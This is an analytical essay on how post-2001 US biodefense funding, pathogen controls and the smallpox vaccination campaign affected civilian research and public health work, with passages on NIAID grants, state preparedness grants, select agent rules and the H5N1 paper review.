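Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, also argued that the government had already decided to spend this money on biodefense, and that if NIH had turned it down, other departments would have spent it with less influence from NIH scientists and without regular grant review. He was probably right, and this was a good reason for NIH to accept it. But he was comparing two ways of running the same security program, so his argument doesn't show how much money other research would have received without one.

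### More dollars and fewer grants

The budget totals also don't show that the number of non-biodefense projects fell. NIAID's non-biodefense grants peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and fell almost 6 percent, to an estimated 3,280, in 2005. Spending on those grants rose from $1,483 million to $1,622 million over the same two years, so the average grant grew 16 percent, from about $426,000 a year to $495,000.

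NIAID blamed inflation in the cost of existing grants when its budget was no longer growing quickly. But a 16 percent increase in two years is more than ordinary inflation. Part of the increase may come from an unusually low starting point. In 2003 NIAID shortened the first year of some projects to save money, and the average grant grew by only 2 percent that year, then by 9 percent in 2004.

Counting grants instead of dollars gives a much higher value of k. From 1996 to 2001, NIAID added about 159 non-biodefense grants a year. Had that growth continued, it would have had about 3,877 in 2005, which is 597 more than it did. Biodefense grants rose by 792 between 2001 and 2005, so k would be 0.75. This estimate is certainly too high, because the earlier growth came while Congress was doubling the NIH budget, and no research agency could have expected that to last. A more cautious estimate assumes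 that non-biodefense grants would have stayed at their 2003 peak. They then fell short by 198 while biodefense grants rose by 396, so k is 0.5.

Even that assumption may overstate how much biodefense displaced other research. NIH blamed a decline in the number of grants across the agency on the end of its budget doubling. The timing supports this. Biodefense spending jumped in 2003, when non-biodefense grants were still increasing. When those grants began to fall in 2004, biodefense spending barely grew, if the previous year's $371 million for buildings is counted. If biodefense had taken money directly from other grants, they should have started falling in 2003.

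As further evidence that other researchers were not losing out, NIAID noted that in 2004 it funded 25.9 percent of biodefense applications and 23.5 percent of the rest. These similar rates don't show that researchers were staying in their old fields, because scientists who see better odds in biodefense will apply there until the odds are about the same. The numbers of awards imply roughly 1,200 biodefense applications and 3,600 others, so biodefense made up a quarter of the total. In 2001 it had accounted for 3 percent of NIAID's active grants.

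When asked whether it was worried about researchers leaving other fields, NIAID said that everyone was still contributing to knowledge of infectious disease, and that influenza experts had helped with SARS without harming influenza research. This is a reasonable answer for neighboring fields, but it would do little to reassure a laboratory studying basic bacterial physiology whose best students had left to work on anthrax.

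### Bacterial physiology

The slides from May 2005 permit a closer look at the kind of research the signers were most worried about. They give separate counts for the two microbial physiology and genetics panels, including the special panels attached to them:

| Fiscal year | Applications | Grants awarded | Success rate | Paid by NIAID | Paid by NIGMS | Paid by other institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
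| 2000 | 371 | 119 | 32% | 25 | 83 | 11 |
| 2001 | 285 | 97 | 34% | 20 | 72 | 5 |
| 2002 | 259 | 106 | 41% | 22 | 80 | 4 |
| 2003 | 379 | 131 | 35% | 26 | 84 | 21 |
| 2004 | 387 | 86 | 22% | 20 | 65 | 1 |

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds basic biology, paid for most of this research. NIGMS had little to do with biodefense, since NIAID handled about 95 percent of NIH's bioterrorism spending.

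The signers were right that the field was in trouble. Awards fell by 28 percent between 2000 and 2004, and an applicant's chance of success dropped from about one in three to less than one in four. But NIAID accounted for only five of the 33 lost awards. The decline also came suddenly in 2004, after the best year of the five, whereas the letter described a shift that began in 2001. This looks more like the end of a budget boom than a transfer from basic microbiology to anthrax research. Biodefense may still have used up the last part of the boom, in which case the loss would have affected NIGMS too.

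The other two panels, for bacteriology and mycology, awarded 157 grants in 2000 and 156 in 2004, with a peak of 210 in 2003. These totals include biodefense grants, so the number of ordinary projects may well have fallen. Awards from the four regular panels alone fell by 46 percent, but the fall is only 12 percent when the special panels are included.

NIH's broader count of bacteriology research cannot settle the question, because its hundreds of search terms included penicillin, Lyme disease and a vaccine against tooth decay. The total could have risen even while research on how ordinary bacteria grow and divide was shrinking. NIAID's claim that infectious disease research had grown and the signers' claim that their part of it had not could therefore both be true.

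On March 17, 2005, 77 of NIH's own researchers also wrote to Zerhouni about the agency's neglect of basic microbiology. Unlike the first group, they avoided blaming biodefense, according to Miller in *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

### The anthrax vaccine transfer

In one case, NIAID clearly took money from other research to pay for biodefense. In 2003 the administration wanted it to develop a new anthrax vaccine and obtain 25 million doses. NIH had never bought medicines before. Fauci arranged with the White House budget office to add $250 million to NIAID's budget, but Congress objected to a research agency doing procurement and removed the money. Fauci told Birmingham that this left him with "an unfunded mandate." Miller reports in *NIAID's Pother Over Procurement* that Fauci blamed a misunderstanding over the word "procurement."

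The budget office then told NIAID to find the money, by now $233 million, in its existing budget. NIAID spread the cost over two years. Infection Control Today's *Infectious Diseases and HIV Physicians Oppose Shifting NIAID Research Dollars* (2003) put the 2003 portion at $145 million. A quarter of that reportedly came from AIDS research, a quarter from other non-biodefense research and half from biodefense. Fauci said that biodefense would cover all of the 2004 portion. By these figures, civilian programs lost about $73 million, a little under a third of the total. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Moves $35M from AIDS to Anthrax Research* (2003) relayed a BBC report that $35 million was taken from AIDS research, which is consistent with the one-quarter share.

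For this transfer alone, k was 1, because every dollar taken from civilian research went to biodefense. The remaining $160 million was already biodefense money. The loss was about 3 percent of NIAID's non-biodefense budget for the year. If NIAID's table still counts the $73 million as non-biodefense spending, actual non-biodefense spending in 2003 was nearer $2,372 million, 10 percent more than in 2002. The transfer therefore does not overturn the estimate for the whole period, but it shows that reserved budgets did not always protect other research.

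NIAID spread the cut thinly by shortening projects funded that year by six months, so a five-year grant became four and a half years. Mario Stevenson, an HIV researcher at the University of Massachusetts, said this affected almost everyone with a NIAID grant because they would have to compete for renewal sooner. The cut also shortened biodefense grants. Alex Strongin's team at the Burnham Institute, which was looking for drugs against the anthrax toxin, asked for five years and got three and a half. The cut accounted for six months of that difference.

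AIDS researchers protested the loudest. They persuaded Representative Henry Waxman and Senator Jeff Bingaman to ask Congress to reverse the decision. Miller reported in *Vaccine deal turnaround* that Arlen Specter and Tom Harkin, the senators in charge of the NIH budget, had already warned the budget office in May not to use that year's funds before talking to them. The Infectious Diseases Society of America and its HIV branch suggested that the new Department of Homeland Security pay instead, since Congress had given it money for this purpose. Doug Richman, who directed an AIDS research center in San Diego, doubted Fauci's assurance that the cut was a one-time event. He had temporarily closed the center in 2002 after an earlier adjustment, and he complained that nobody could tell which cuts were paying for biodefense.

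In October 2003 NIAID awarded $71.3 million to the British company Avecia and $80.3 million to the Californian company VaxGen for trials and initial production of new anthrax vaccines. Each company was to make 3 million doses, according to *NIAID funds further development of new anthrax vaccines* (2003), a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. NIAID director Anthony Fauci expected Project BioShield, a separate fund of $5.6 billion over ten years, to pay for later purchases.

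A similar dispute began in September 2026. House Appropriations Committee Democrats, in *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (2026), accused defense officials of trying to divert billions of dollars from NIH. Gould (2026), in *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use*, reported that the military was short of cash because of war. Donovan (2026), a critic of the plan, describes in *Inside the DoW’s Raid on NIH Funds* an agreement between the NIH director and a senior defense official that permits transfers of practically any size to develop medical defenses against pandemics and weapons. The agreement does not itself move any money, and its effect on research will depend on how much is transferred and which programs supply it. If the transfers are as large as the Democrats fear, they will far exceed the $73 million of 2003.

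### What the money built

By the end of fiscal 2004, NIAID had funded at least 60 major biodefense initiatives, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, the institute's review of its own work. They included eight regional centers of excellence, two national laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens (in Boston and Galveston), and nine smaller regional laboratories. Researchers had sequenced the genomes of all the agents the government considered most threatening and developed new animal models for testing drugs.

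The regional centers gave universities a large part in the program. The University of Texas Medical Branch led one of these centers, which brought together 22 institutions in five states and expected to receive about $48 million over four and a half years. The center's director, David Walker, said its members already had hundreds of person-years of experience with the priority pathogens.

NIH reported that the new money had increased the number of scientists in bacteriology as well as the number of projects. Alfred Sommer, dean of the public health school at Johns Hopkins University, had predicted that many newcomers would contribute little and drop out, but that some talented people would make a career in the field. But the money did not always reach people who already had the skills. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania was one of only two researchers in the United States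 known to have worked on true smallpox protein before September 2001, and NIAID rejected her application.

The benefits for vaccines are harder to trace. In August 2003 NIAID announced that a fast-acting Ebola vaccine had protected monkeys. This was a real advance, but the research had probably begun before most of the new money arrived, and protecting monkeys is an early step toward a human vaccine. For Covid-19, the most plausible link is the original SARS coronavirus, which NIAID included among the pathogens eligible for biodefense research funding. That made money available for coronavirus research, but proving that the Covid-19 vaccines depended on it would require tracing particular grants to particular discoveries.

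Biodefense funding lasted much longer than the anthrax scare. In early 2026 about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget still supported research on dangerous pathogens and related threats, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. By then the institute's staff had received orders to delete "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, and some expected both subjects, along with HIV research, to lose priority in a reorganization.

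## Bioterrorism preparedness in US health departments and the smallpox vaccination campaign

NIH could spend its biodefense money by giving more grants to more laboratories, but state and local health departments had less room to expand. The median local department had only 13 full-time employees, according to Gursky's *Progress and Peril* (2003). After the anthrax attacks, health departments had to prepare for bioterrorism as well as vaccinate children, trace the contacts of tuberculosis patients and investigate food poisoning.

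### The preparedness grants

Federal spending on state and local public health preparedness rose from $67 million in fiscal 2001 to $940 million in fiscal 2002, according to Trust for America's Health's *Ready or Not?* (2003). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) distributed nearly all of it to 62 governments: the states, the territories, Washington, D.C., New York City, Chicago and Los Angeles County.

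Each state received $5 million plus an amount based on its population. CDC released 20 percent immediately and the rest after federal officials approved the state's plan. The money had to go to planning, disease surveillance, laboratories, communications technology, public information and training, so health departments could not spend it on services such as dental care or family planning.

Much of this work is also useful against ordinary disease, since the people who would investigate a smallpox attack can also investigate measles. Health officials call this "dual benefit." Gursky interviewed 42 state and local officials, and 36 wanted to use the grants for both purposes. One from a southern state said there wasn't enough everyday bioterrorism work to keep specialists busy, but there was plenty of related work for them. However, 11 of the 42 complained that CDC's rules were too rigid and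 pushed them toward narrow, separate programs.

### Did states cut their own spending?

A state that receives federal money for disease surveillance can spend less of its own money on it. Economists typically estimate that each new dollar of outside funding raises a local health department's total spending by 30 to 70 cents. If the preparedness grants had that effect, and the money that states withdrew had paid for civilian work, k would be between 0.3 and 0.7.

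State budgets appear at first to fit this prediction. Trust for America's Health found that 32 states and Washington, D.C. cut their public health budgets between fiscal 2002 and 2003. Michigan made the largest cut, 24 percent. One health department in northern Colorado gained $100,000 in federal preparedness money but lost $700,000 to state cuts. In the summer of 2003, it faced more than 500 cases of West Nile virus with a reduced staff.

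But states also faced a combined deficit of $49.1 billion when they wrote their 2003 budgets, and a further shortfall of $17.5 billion appeared during the year. They would have cut many services even without the grants.

The grant formula allows a rough test of whether the grants caused the cuts. Every state received the same $5 million base, so small states got more per resident (about $13 in Wyoming, compared with $2 to $3 in California). If the grants had caused the cuts, small states should have been more likely to make them. But six of the ten least populous states cut their public health budgets, a slightly smaller share than the 26 of the other 40. Laboratory funding should also have been cut more often than public health budgets overall, because the grants paid for laboratories directly, but about the same number of states (30) cut it. These comparisons suggest that the deficits were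 the main cause, though they count states rather than dollars and so could miss a moderate effect of the grants.

CBS News' *Bioterror Prep Gets Short Shrift* noted that CDC did not track whether states were replacing their own money with the federal grants, so better evidence is scarce. Federal auditors who examined one state's program found no sign of such replacement. The historians Markowitz and Rosner argued that much of the grants' early promise was wasted, and blamed both the states' financial crises and the federal government for shifting its attention to smallpox and Iraq.

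### The smallpox campaign

On November 22, 2002, CDC gave the 62 governments 17 days to submit plans for a smallpox vaccination program and told them to pay for it out of their existing bioterrorism grants. Smallpox no longer occurred naturally, and the US had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, but the administration feared that terrorists or a hostile government might have the virus. When President Bush announced the program in December, he said the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

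The CDC wanted to vaccinate about 500,000 volunteer health workers in 30 days, starting on January 24, 2003. They would form teams that could investigate an outbreak, treat patients and vaccinate the public. A second stage would cover up to 10 million more health workers, police officers and firefighters. The figures below come from *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, and the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005).

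| Date | Civilians vaccinated | Share of the 500,000 target |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2003 | 7,354 | 1.5% |
| April 4, 2003 | 31,297 | 6% |
| July 25, 2003 | 38,004 | 8% |
| July 31, 2004 | 39,579 | 8% |

CDC's director later suggested that 50,000 might be enough, without explaining why, and the campaign missed that target too.

Many health workers didn't want the vaccine. It contains a live virus that can spread to other people and is dangerous to patients with weak immune systems. The federal government had no program to compensate people injured by the vaccine until the end of April 2003. In late March, three people died of heart attacks within weeks of vaccination. Later study found no sign that the vaccine had raised the risk of heart attack, but by then some recipients had developed heart inflammation that was probably connected to the vaccine. Vaccinations fell from 3,000 to 5,000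 a week to a few hundred a week by the end of April.

Stritzel asks which audience has to accept a security claim. In this case, the administration could redirect the grants without health workers' agreement but needed it to vaccinate them. In two surveys in late 2002, 61 and 73 percent of health workers, mostly from emergency departments, said they were willing to be vaccinated. Far fewer came forward, so the campaign was very small even though health departments had done most of the planning that a large one required. Some newspapers called those who declined "refuseniks," and some doctors reported that people had called them unpatriotic. The armed forces, where vaccination was compulsory for designated personnel, had vaccinated more than 631,000 people by August 2004.

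### Where the staff came from

The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) surveyed its member health departments before the first civilian received the vaccine. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003) reports that 79 percent of the 539 agencies that answered a question about other bioterrorism work said smallpox planning had harmed it. GAO, citing the same survey, reports that about 53 percent had diverted resources from services such as childhood immunization to smallpox and other bioterrorism work. The smallpox campaign seems to have displaced other security work even more often than civilian work. One-third of agencies said preparedness planning had helped their other activities, mainly by improving relations with local partners.

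NACCHO also found that departments in 182 jurisdictions had delayed or canceled clinics for services such as childhood and influenza immunization, according to Infection Control Today's *NACCHO official says unfunded smallpox vaccination program hurts readiness*. Most of the country's roughly 3,000 local health agencies did not take part.

The best-known case was Seattle, which was having its worst tuberculosis outbreak in 30 years. Alonzo Plough, the city's public health director, said in the CBS News report *Smallpox Planning Vs. Polio Shots?* that nurses who might have been tracing patients were attending smallpox planning meetings instead. One homeless man with tuberculosis was not diagnosed until he went to an emergency room in February 2003. Plough also blamed a shrinking budget. Memphis postponed some childhood immunizations and diabetes screenings, and Camden County, New Jersey, canceled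 family planning clinics, but Maryland's health department said it saw no discernible effect on daily operations.

NACCHO was asking Congress for more money, so its members had a reason to emphasize the harm. Its survey did not measure how many hours staff had lost or whether more people became ill. But the reports agree closely on what happened, and CDC did not deny it. Ed Thompson, a CDC deputy director, said that departments would have to get used to handling emergencies alongside their daily work.

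A shortage of money explains only part of the diversion. In January 2003, CDC estimated the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 per person. State and local officials, who also counted planning, training and follow-up, estimated an average above $200, with individual departments' estimates as high as $1,784. By March, departments had committed an average of 93 percent of their bioterrorism grants. Congress then provided another $100 million, and federal officials told the states about it on May 5. The new money came to about $2,500 for each person the civilian campaign vaccinated, more than the highest estimate. But the campaign was nearly over by May, and one local official testified that the money came too late for her agency, which had already cut other commitments.

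Security work can take staff from civilian work even when every dollar for it is new. Suppose a department of 13 people has to assign two of them to smallpox planning for six months. The federal government covers the full cost, but the state takes five months to pass the money on, which was the average delay in Gursky's interviews. Recruiting two nurses takes another three months, so they start work after the campaign has ended. Routine services have lost 12 person-months of work, although their budget was not cut.

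This department's k is 0 when measured in dollars but 1 when measured in staff time over the first six months, because every hour of smallpox work was taken from other work. If the new nurses later spend most of their time on tuberculosis, k could become negative over two or three years, but they can't undo infections that spread in the meantime.

Many states had frozen hiring to save money, and slow purchasing procedures delayed spending. By August 2003 only 24 states had spent or committed at least 90 percent of their 2002 federal grants, so some health departments were short of staff while their states still held unspent money. Trained people were also scarce. State and territorial health departments employed about 1,400 epidemiologists in early 2002, 300 fewer than a decade earlier.

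### What the grants built

The harshest criticism came from Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004), who argued in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* that these programs had caused illness and death and wasted public health resources without evidence of benefit. That claim is too strong for the preparedness grants as a whole.

By late 2003, 43 states had at least one laboratory equipped to handle dangerous airborne agents, but only six states said they had enough. Many local laboratories hired staff, bought equipment and arranged to operate around the clock, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. Some also began genetic typing of microbes, which can show whether scattered cases of food poisoning have a common source. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* points out that nearly all health departments can now mobilize staff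 and distribute medicines in an emergency, which was not true before 2001.

Even the smallpox campaign had some benefits. In May and June 2003, pet prairie dogs spread monkeypox, a disease related to smallpox, to people in six Midwestern states. Health workers had recently learned to recognize the rashes such diseases cause, and the states had smallpox vaccine and people trained to give it. Thirty people received the vaccine because of the outbreak. But the new reporting links worked less well than planned, and CDC did not learn of the first cases for 13 days.

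The preparedness program then took on a new purpose. As H5N1 avian influenza spread through Asia in 2004 and 2005, the federal government began paying states to plan for a pandemic. State health departments eventually received $550 million for this planning, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. At least some of the money went through the recipients of the bioterrorism grants, and CDC awarded the last $24 million in September 2008, according to CDC's *PHEP Timeline*. The H1N1 influenza pandemic began about seven months later.

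Health departments therefore met the 2009 pandemic with plans, laboratories and staff that security money had helped to pay for. These plausibly helped, since a pandemic calls for the same disease tracking and mass vaccination as a smallpox attack. How much they helped is much less certain, because every state had received the grants and there was no unfunded state to compare them with.

### When the concern faded

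The smallpox campaign never officially ended, but it vaccinated only five people in August 2004. That July, the Senate Intelligence Committee had described the evidence that Iraq possessed smallpox as weak, and a senior government adviser had said that vaccinating emergency workers was no longer necessary.

The grants lasted longer but shrank, at their lowest to about 40 percent below their 2006 peak. They were about $584 million in 2013, according to HHS's *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, and had recovered to $735 million by 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025). Consumer prices had risen by nearly three-quarters since 2002, so the 2024 grants bought less than half as much as the first ones. The grants are still the only federal preparedness funding for health departments, according to CDC's *Public Health Emergency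 Preparedness (PHEP)* (2026).

As the grants fell, health departments reduced their staff and preparedness work. Local departments eliminated more than 55,000 positions of all kinds between 2008 and 2017, according to *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*. The recession that began in late 2007 accounts for many of the cuts, and nobody has worked out how many of these positions the grants had funded. But an epidemiologist hired with bioterrorism money in 2002 might well have spent most of her time on ordinary outbreaks, so losing her when the grant shrank would also have hurt her department's routine work.

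## US controls on dangerous pathogens and their effect on laboratories

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government gave laboratories new funding and imposed new rules. Anyone keeping virulent anthrax bacteria, including veterinary researchers who had never received a biodefense grant, now needed a registered laboratory and an FBI background check. Controls like these can shrink civilian research without cutting its budget, because they make each experiment slower and more expensive.

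### How the rules work

The first controls followed a fraud in 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, who had trained in microbiology and had ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used faked letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015), no law stopped Harris from owning the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, and controls on shipping them. Laboratories that already had samples and never shipped any did not have to register, so when the FBI asked the CDC in 2001 which laboratories held anthrax, the CDC could give only a partial list.

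Two laws then extended the controls to possession. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. It also barred several categories of people from select agents, including those with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, anyone ever committed to a mental institution and, unless they are permanent US residents, citizens of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required every laboratory that possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to register.

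To register, a laboratory lists its pathogens, its staff, its rooms and the work it plans to do. The FBI checks each person's records against the barred categories and repeats the check every three years. Inspectors visit before the laboratory can start, and the government must approve each later transfer of a select agent. Inspectors can suspend a laboratory's registration or refer it for a fine. The Federation of American Scientists notes two cases in which laboratories paid between $40,000 and $1 million over restricted genetic experiments. After a presidential order in 2010, regulators added stricter rules for the 13 most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that hold these need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing assessments of their staff.

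At the end of 2024, 230 institutions and 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2024). Inspectors made 196 visits that year and revoked no registrations. The program barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country illegally.

### The case for the controls

Many select agents live in soil or animals, so a determined microbiologist could find some of them without stealing from a laboratory. But some laboratories keep purified strains of the most dangerous ones, as the National Academies point out, and their staff know how to grow them. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory for 30 years. A site inspection would probably stop an outsider like Harris, but a records check is a much weaker defense against a trusted employee, so the stricter rules require continuing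 assessments.

Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. This is a good record, though there is no comparable count from before the laws. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal analysis, points out that the controls cover only whole genomes, not shorter genetic sequences that could be dangerous.

Most researchers who work under the rules accept the need for them. Morse cites a survey in which 93.4 percent of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, although many feared an accidental violation would damage their careers.

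### Research before and after the laws

In May 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of the laws' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared research papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, leaving out review articles and other papers that the laws would not affect. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list. They counted papers, authors and institutions that published together, and took funding figures from two databases of government research awards.

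Scientists published many more papers a year on both pathogens after the laws, and new authors entered the field faster than in *Klebsiella* research. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) lists several predicted harms that did not occur. American scientists did not leave in large numbers, a few "gatekeeper" institutions did not take over the field, and the Army collaborated more than before. However, authors also dropped out faster than in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

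The results on foreign collaboration were mixed. American and foreign scientists wrote more Ebola papers together after 2002. Joint work on anthrax declined, but the decline was in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. If the rules had directly caused this decline, it should have been greatest in research that did require such bacteria. In interviews, scientists told Dias and colleagues that their partnerships had survived but that exchanging samples, particularly with foreign laboratories, had become slow and tedious.

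The largest change was in the number of papers that each million dollars of American funding produced:

| Organism | On the list? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Casman told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that the cost of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. But the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half, although *Klebsiella* research faced no new rules. If anthrax and Ebola research would have followed the same trend without the rules, the increase beyond that trend was 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola.

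### Were the rules or the money responsible?

*Klebsiella* research is a reasonable control for changes that affected all of microbiology, such as universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. It cannot be used to separate the effect of the rules from that of the biodefense money, because both reached anthrax and Ebola research at about the same time. Annual anthrax papers rose even though papers per dollar fell so far, so anthrax funding must have grown more than fivefold.

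Growth that fast lowers the ratio by itself, because papers appear years after the grants that pay for them. Suppose each $1 million of funding produces 17 papers two years later, and funding jumps from $1 million to $6 million a year. NIAID's biodefense budget grew by roughly that proportion in 2003. For the next two years, output stays at 17 papers a year, or just under three per million dollars. The ratio then returns to 17. It averages about 12 over the first six years, so the delay could explain a steep fall at the start but not one that lasted.

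The money also paid for different work. Morse points to the cost of laboratory animals and of animal studies under high containment. NIAID's two anthrax vaccine contracts of 2003 were worth $151.6 million. At the old rate of papers per dollar, that sum would have produced more than 2,500 papers, but companies that run vaccine trials and make doses publish very little. If the funding databases included such contracts, the contracts would have lowered the anthrax figure in particular.

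Laboratory construction may have had a similar effect. The number of American laboratories for the most dangerous viruses, including those under development, rose from five before the 2001 attacks to at least 15 in 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009).

In the years that Dias and colleagues studied, the rules treated anthrax and Ebola alike, yet the cost of an anthrax paper rose much more, which is further evidence that money mattered. Existing security at Ebola laboratories probably doesn't explain the difference, because the rules seem to have added long delays even at secure sites. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's laboratory in Maryland, told Grant that getting into its top-security area took about a month in 1998. By 2010 new staff needed six to nine months to enter the lower-security laboratory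 where they trained.

The rules almost certainly raised costs too. Some researchers told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. If it doubled the cost of a paper, it would more than account for the increase in the cost of an Ebola paper, but an anthrax paper's cost would still have nearly doubled for some other reason. The rules may therefore explain much of the increase for Ebola, while most of the increase for anthrax probably came from the surge in funding. Morse interprets the study similarly, but is not a neutral judge, being a CDC scientist who helped design the 1996 controls.

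Salmonella could be a better control, because biodefense money helped NIAID's spending on it grow rapidly but the select agent rules don't cover it. If papers per dollar fell as steeply for salmonella as for Ebola, rapid growth in spending would explain both declines better than the rules would. Germany is another useful comparison, because it passed no new biosecurity law after 2001 and continued to rely on its public health and laboratory safety rules.

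### The cost of compliance

In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds. Casman also heard of grant money going to cameras, guards and walls. The ratio k does not reflect this diversion at all. If a laboratory spends $150,000 of a $1 million grant on security, the civilian research budget is still $1 million, but only $850,000 of it pays for research.

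The cost of delays is harder to estimate. Nancy Connell, who ran a biodefense center in New Jersey, had $3 million from the Pentagon to study how people respond to anthrax infection. Wilkie reports in *Today's World* that the right strain took almost three years to reach her. Hensley spent nine months trying to get a German institute to share a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Hensley said that other countries had copied the American rules and become reluctant to share samples. The controls, which were meant to make biodefense research safer, could therefore also slow it.

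For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed staff at universities, companies and public health laboratories. They found that some institutions had cut their visiting scientist programs to save on personnel checks, and others had stopped select agent research because of the expense and paperwork. Delays may also lead researchers to switch to pathogens that the rules do not cover. The interviews do not show how common these effects are, and Berger and colleagues say there is little, if any, quantitative data on them.

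Registrations have fallen. At the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval. By 2024, the number of people had dropped by about a third. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Cost may still have been a reason, since a university may decide it doesn't need a pathogen once keeping it becomes too expensive. Fading interest in bioterrorism could also explain much of the decline.

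Some losses would not appear in these figures. The scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that curators had destroyed many collections of microbes rather than register them. Such losses would be permanent, unlike delays to grants, which can still produce results. Morse replies that the program tried to place unwanted collections elsewhere and that some had been short of money anyway.

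### The bird flu papers

The select agent rules mainly control who can handle dangerous pathogens, but the US government has also tried to control what scientists publish about them. By 2011, two NIH-funded teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

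The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, reviewed both papers that fall. It recommended leaving out details that would let others repeat the experiments, because it judged the possible harm greater than the benefit, as *The NSABB Recommendations* explains. In December the Department of Health and Human Services asked the journals to comply. The recommendation was not binding, but Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The journals agreed in principle to cut the details if the government found a way to share them with scientists who needed them, and held back both papers in the meantime.

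The World Health Organization advised full publication in February 2012. At the end of March, the NSABB met to consider revised versions of the two papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, according to NSABB (2012). Differences between the experiments may help explain the votes. Kawaoka had put an H5N1 gene into the 2009 swine flu virus, and the resulting virus infected ferrets without killing them. Fouchier had shown that H5N1 could become more contagious without mixing with another virus.

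Kawaoka thought the board had changed its mind because it better understood the benefits for public health. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he said his team had been able to explain how few mutations the H5N1 viruses already in circulation would need. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted to publish only one of the papers, wrote to NIH to criticize the process, as The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports.

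The government approved publication in April, and *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June, more than six months after the authors had received the board's first recommendation. The review therefore delayed and changed the papers but did not suppress them. The board approved revised versions, not the originals it had first reviewed. It had no legal power to stop publication, and relied on the journals and on scientists who depended on government grants to cooperate.

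The day before the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) announced its votes, the US government launched a new policy on research that others could misuse, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Berger and colleagues found that the cost of such policies depends on how many proposals an institution has to screen, not only on the few that turn out to be dangerous. Some researchers complained that the reviews duplicated other reviews and stigmatized their work.

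### Controls in other fields

Entry costs would matter in almost any field, and they fall hardest on small groups. If guards, alarms and paperwork cost $200,000 a year, they use 4 percent of a $5 million program's budget but 40 percent of a $500,000 program's. Security agencies can cover these costs for the teams they fund, so controls may favor security work even when the same rules apply to everyone.

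Limits on foreign researchers can also affect far more people than they formally exclude. The pathogen rules bar citizens of only a few countries, and only 18 people were barred in 2024, compared with 4,210 approvals. But foreign laboratories that receive money from NIAID must also meet American standards, and slow transfers can end a partnership that the law allows. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 was much broader, because it covered all foreigners.

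Review before publication is likely to do more harm in fields that move quickly. A six-month delay made little difference to the value of the bird flu papers, but it could make a test of an AI model obsolete if the developer has replaced the model by then. Controls on physical samples have the advantage that scientists can often publish what they learn from a pathogen while it stays locked up. But if the findings themselves could help an attacker, as officials feared with bird flu, a government that wants to control the risk also has to restrict what scientists publish.

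## AIDS as a security threat and spending on other diseases

The US government restricted research on anthrax and bird flu because someone might use the results to make a weapon. Hardly anyone feared HIV as a weapon, but in 2000 politicians began to call AIDS a security threat, and foreign aid for AIDS then grew sharply. This is the best-known case in which a security argument came before a large rise in civilian health spending. It is unclear how much of the rise the argument caused, and whether the money came out of spending on other diseases.

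### From the Security Council to PEPFAR

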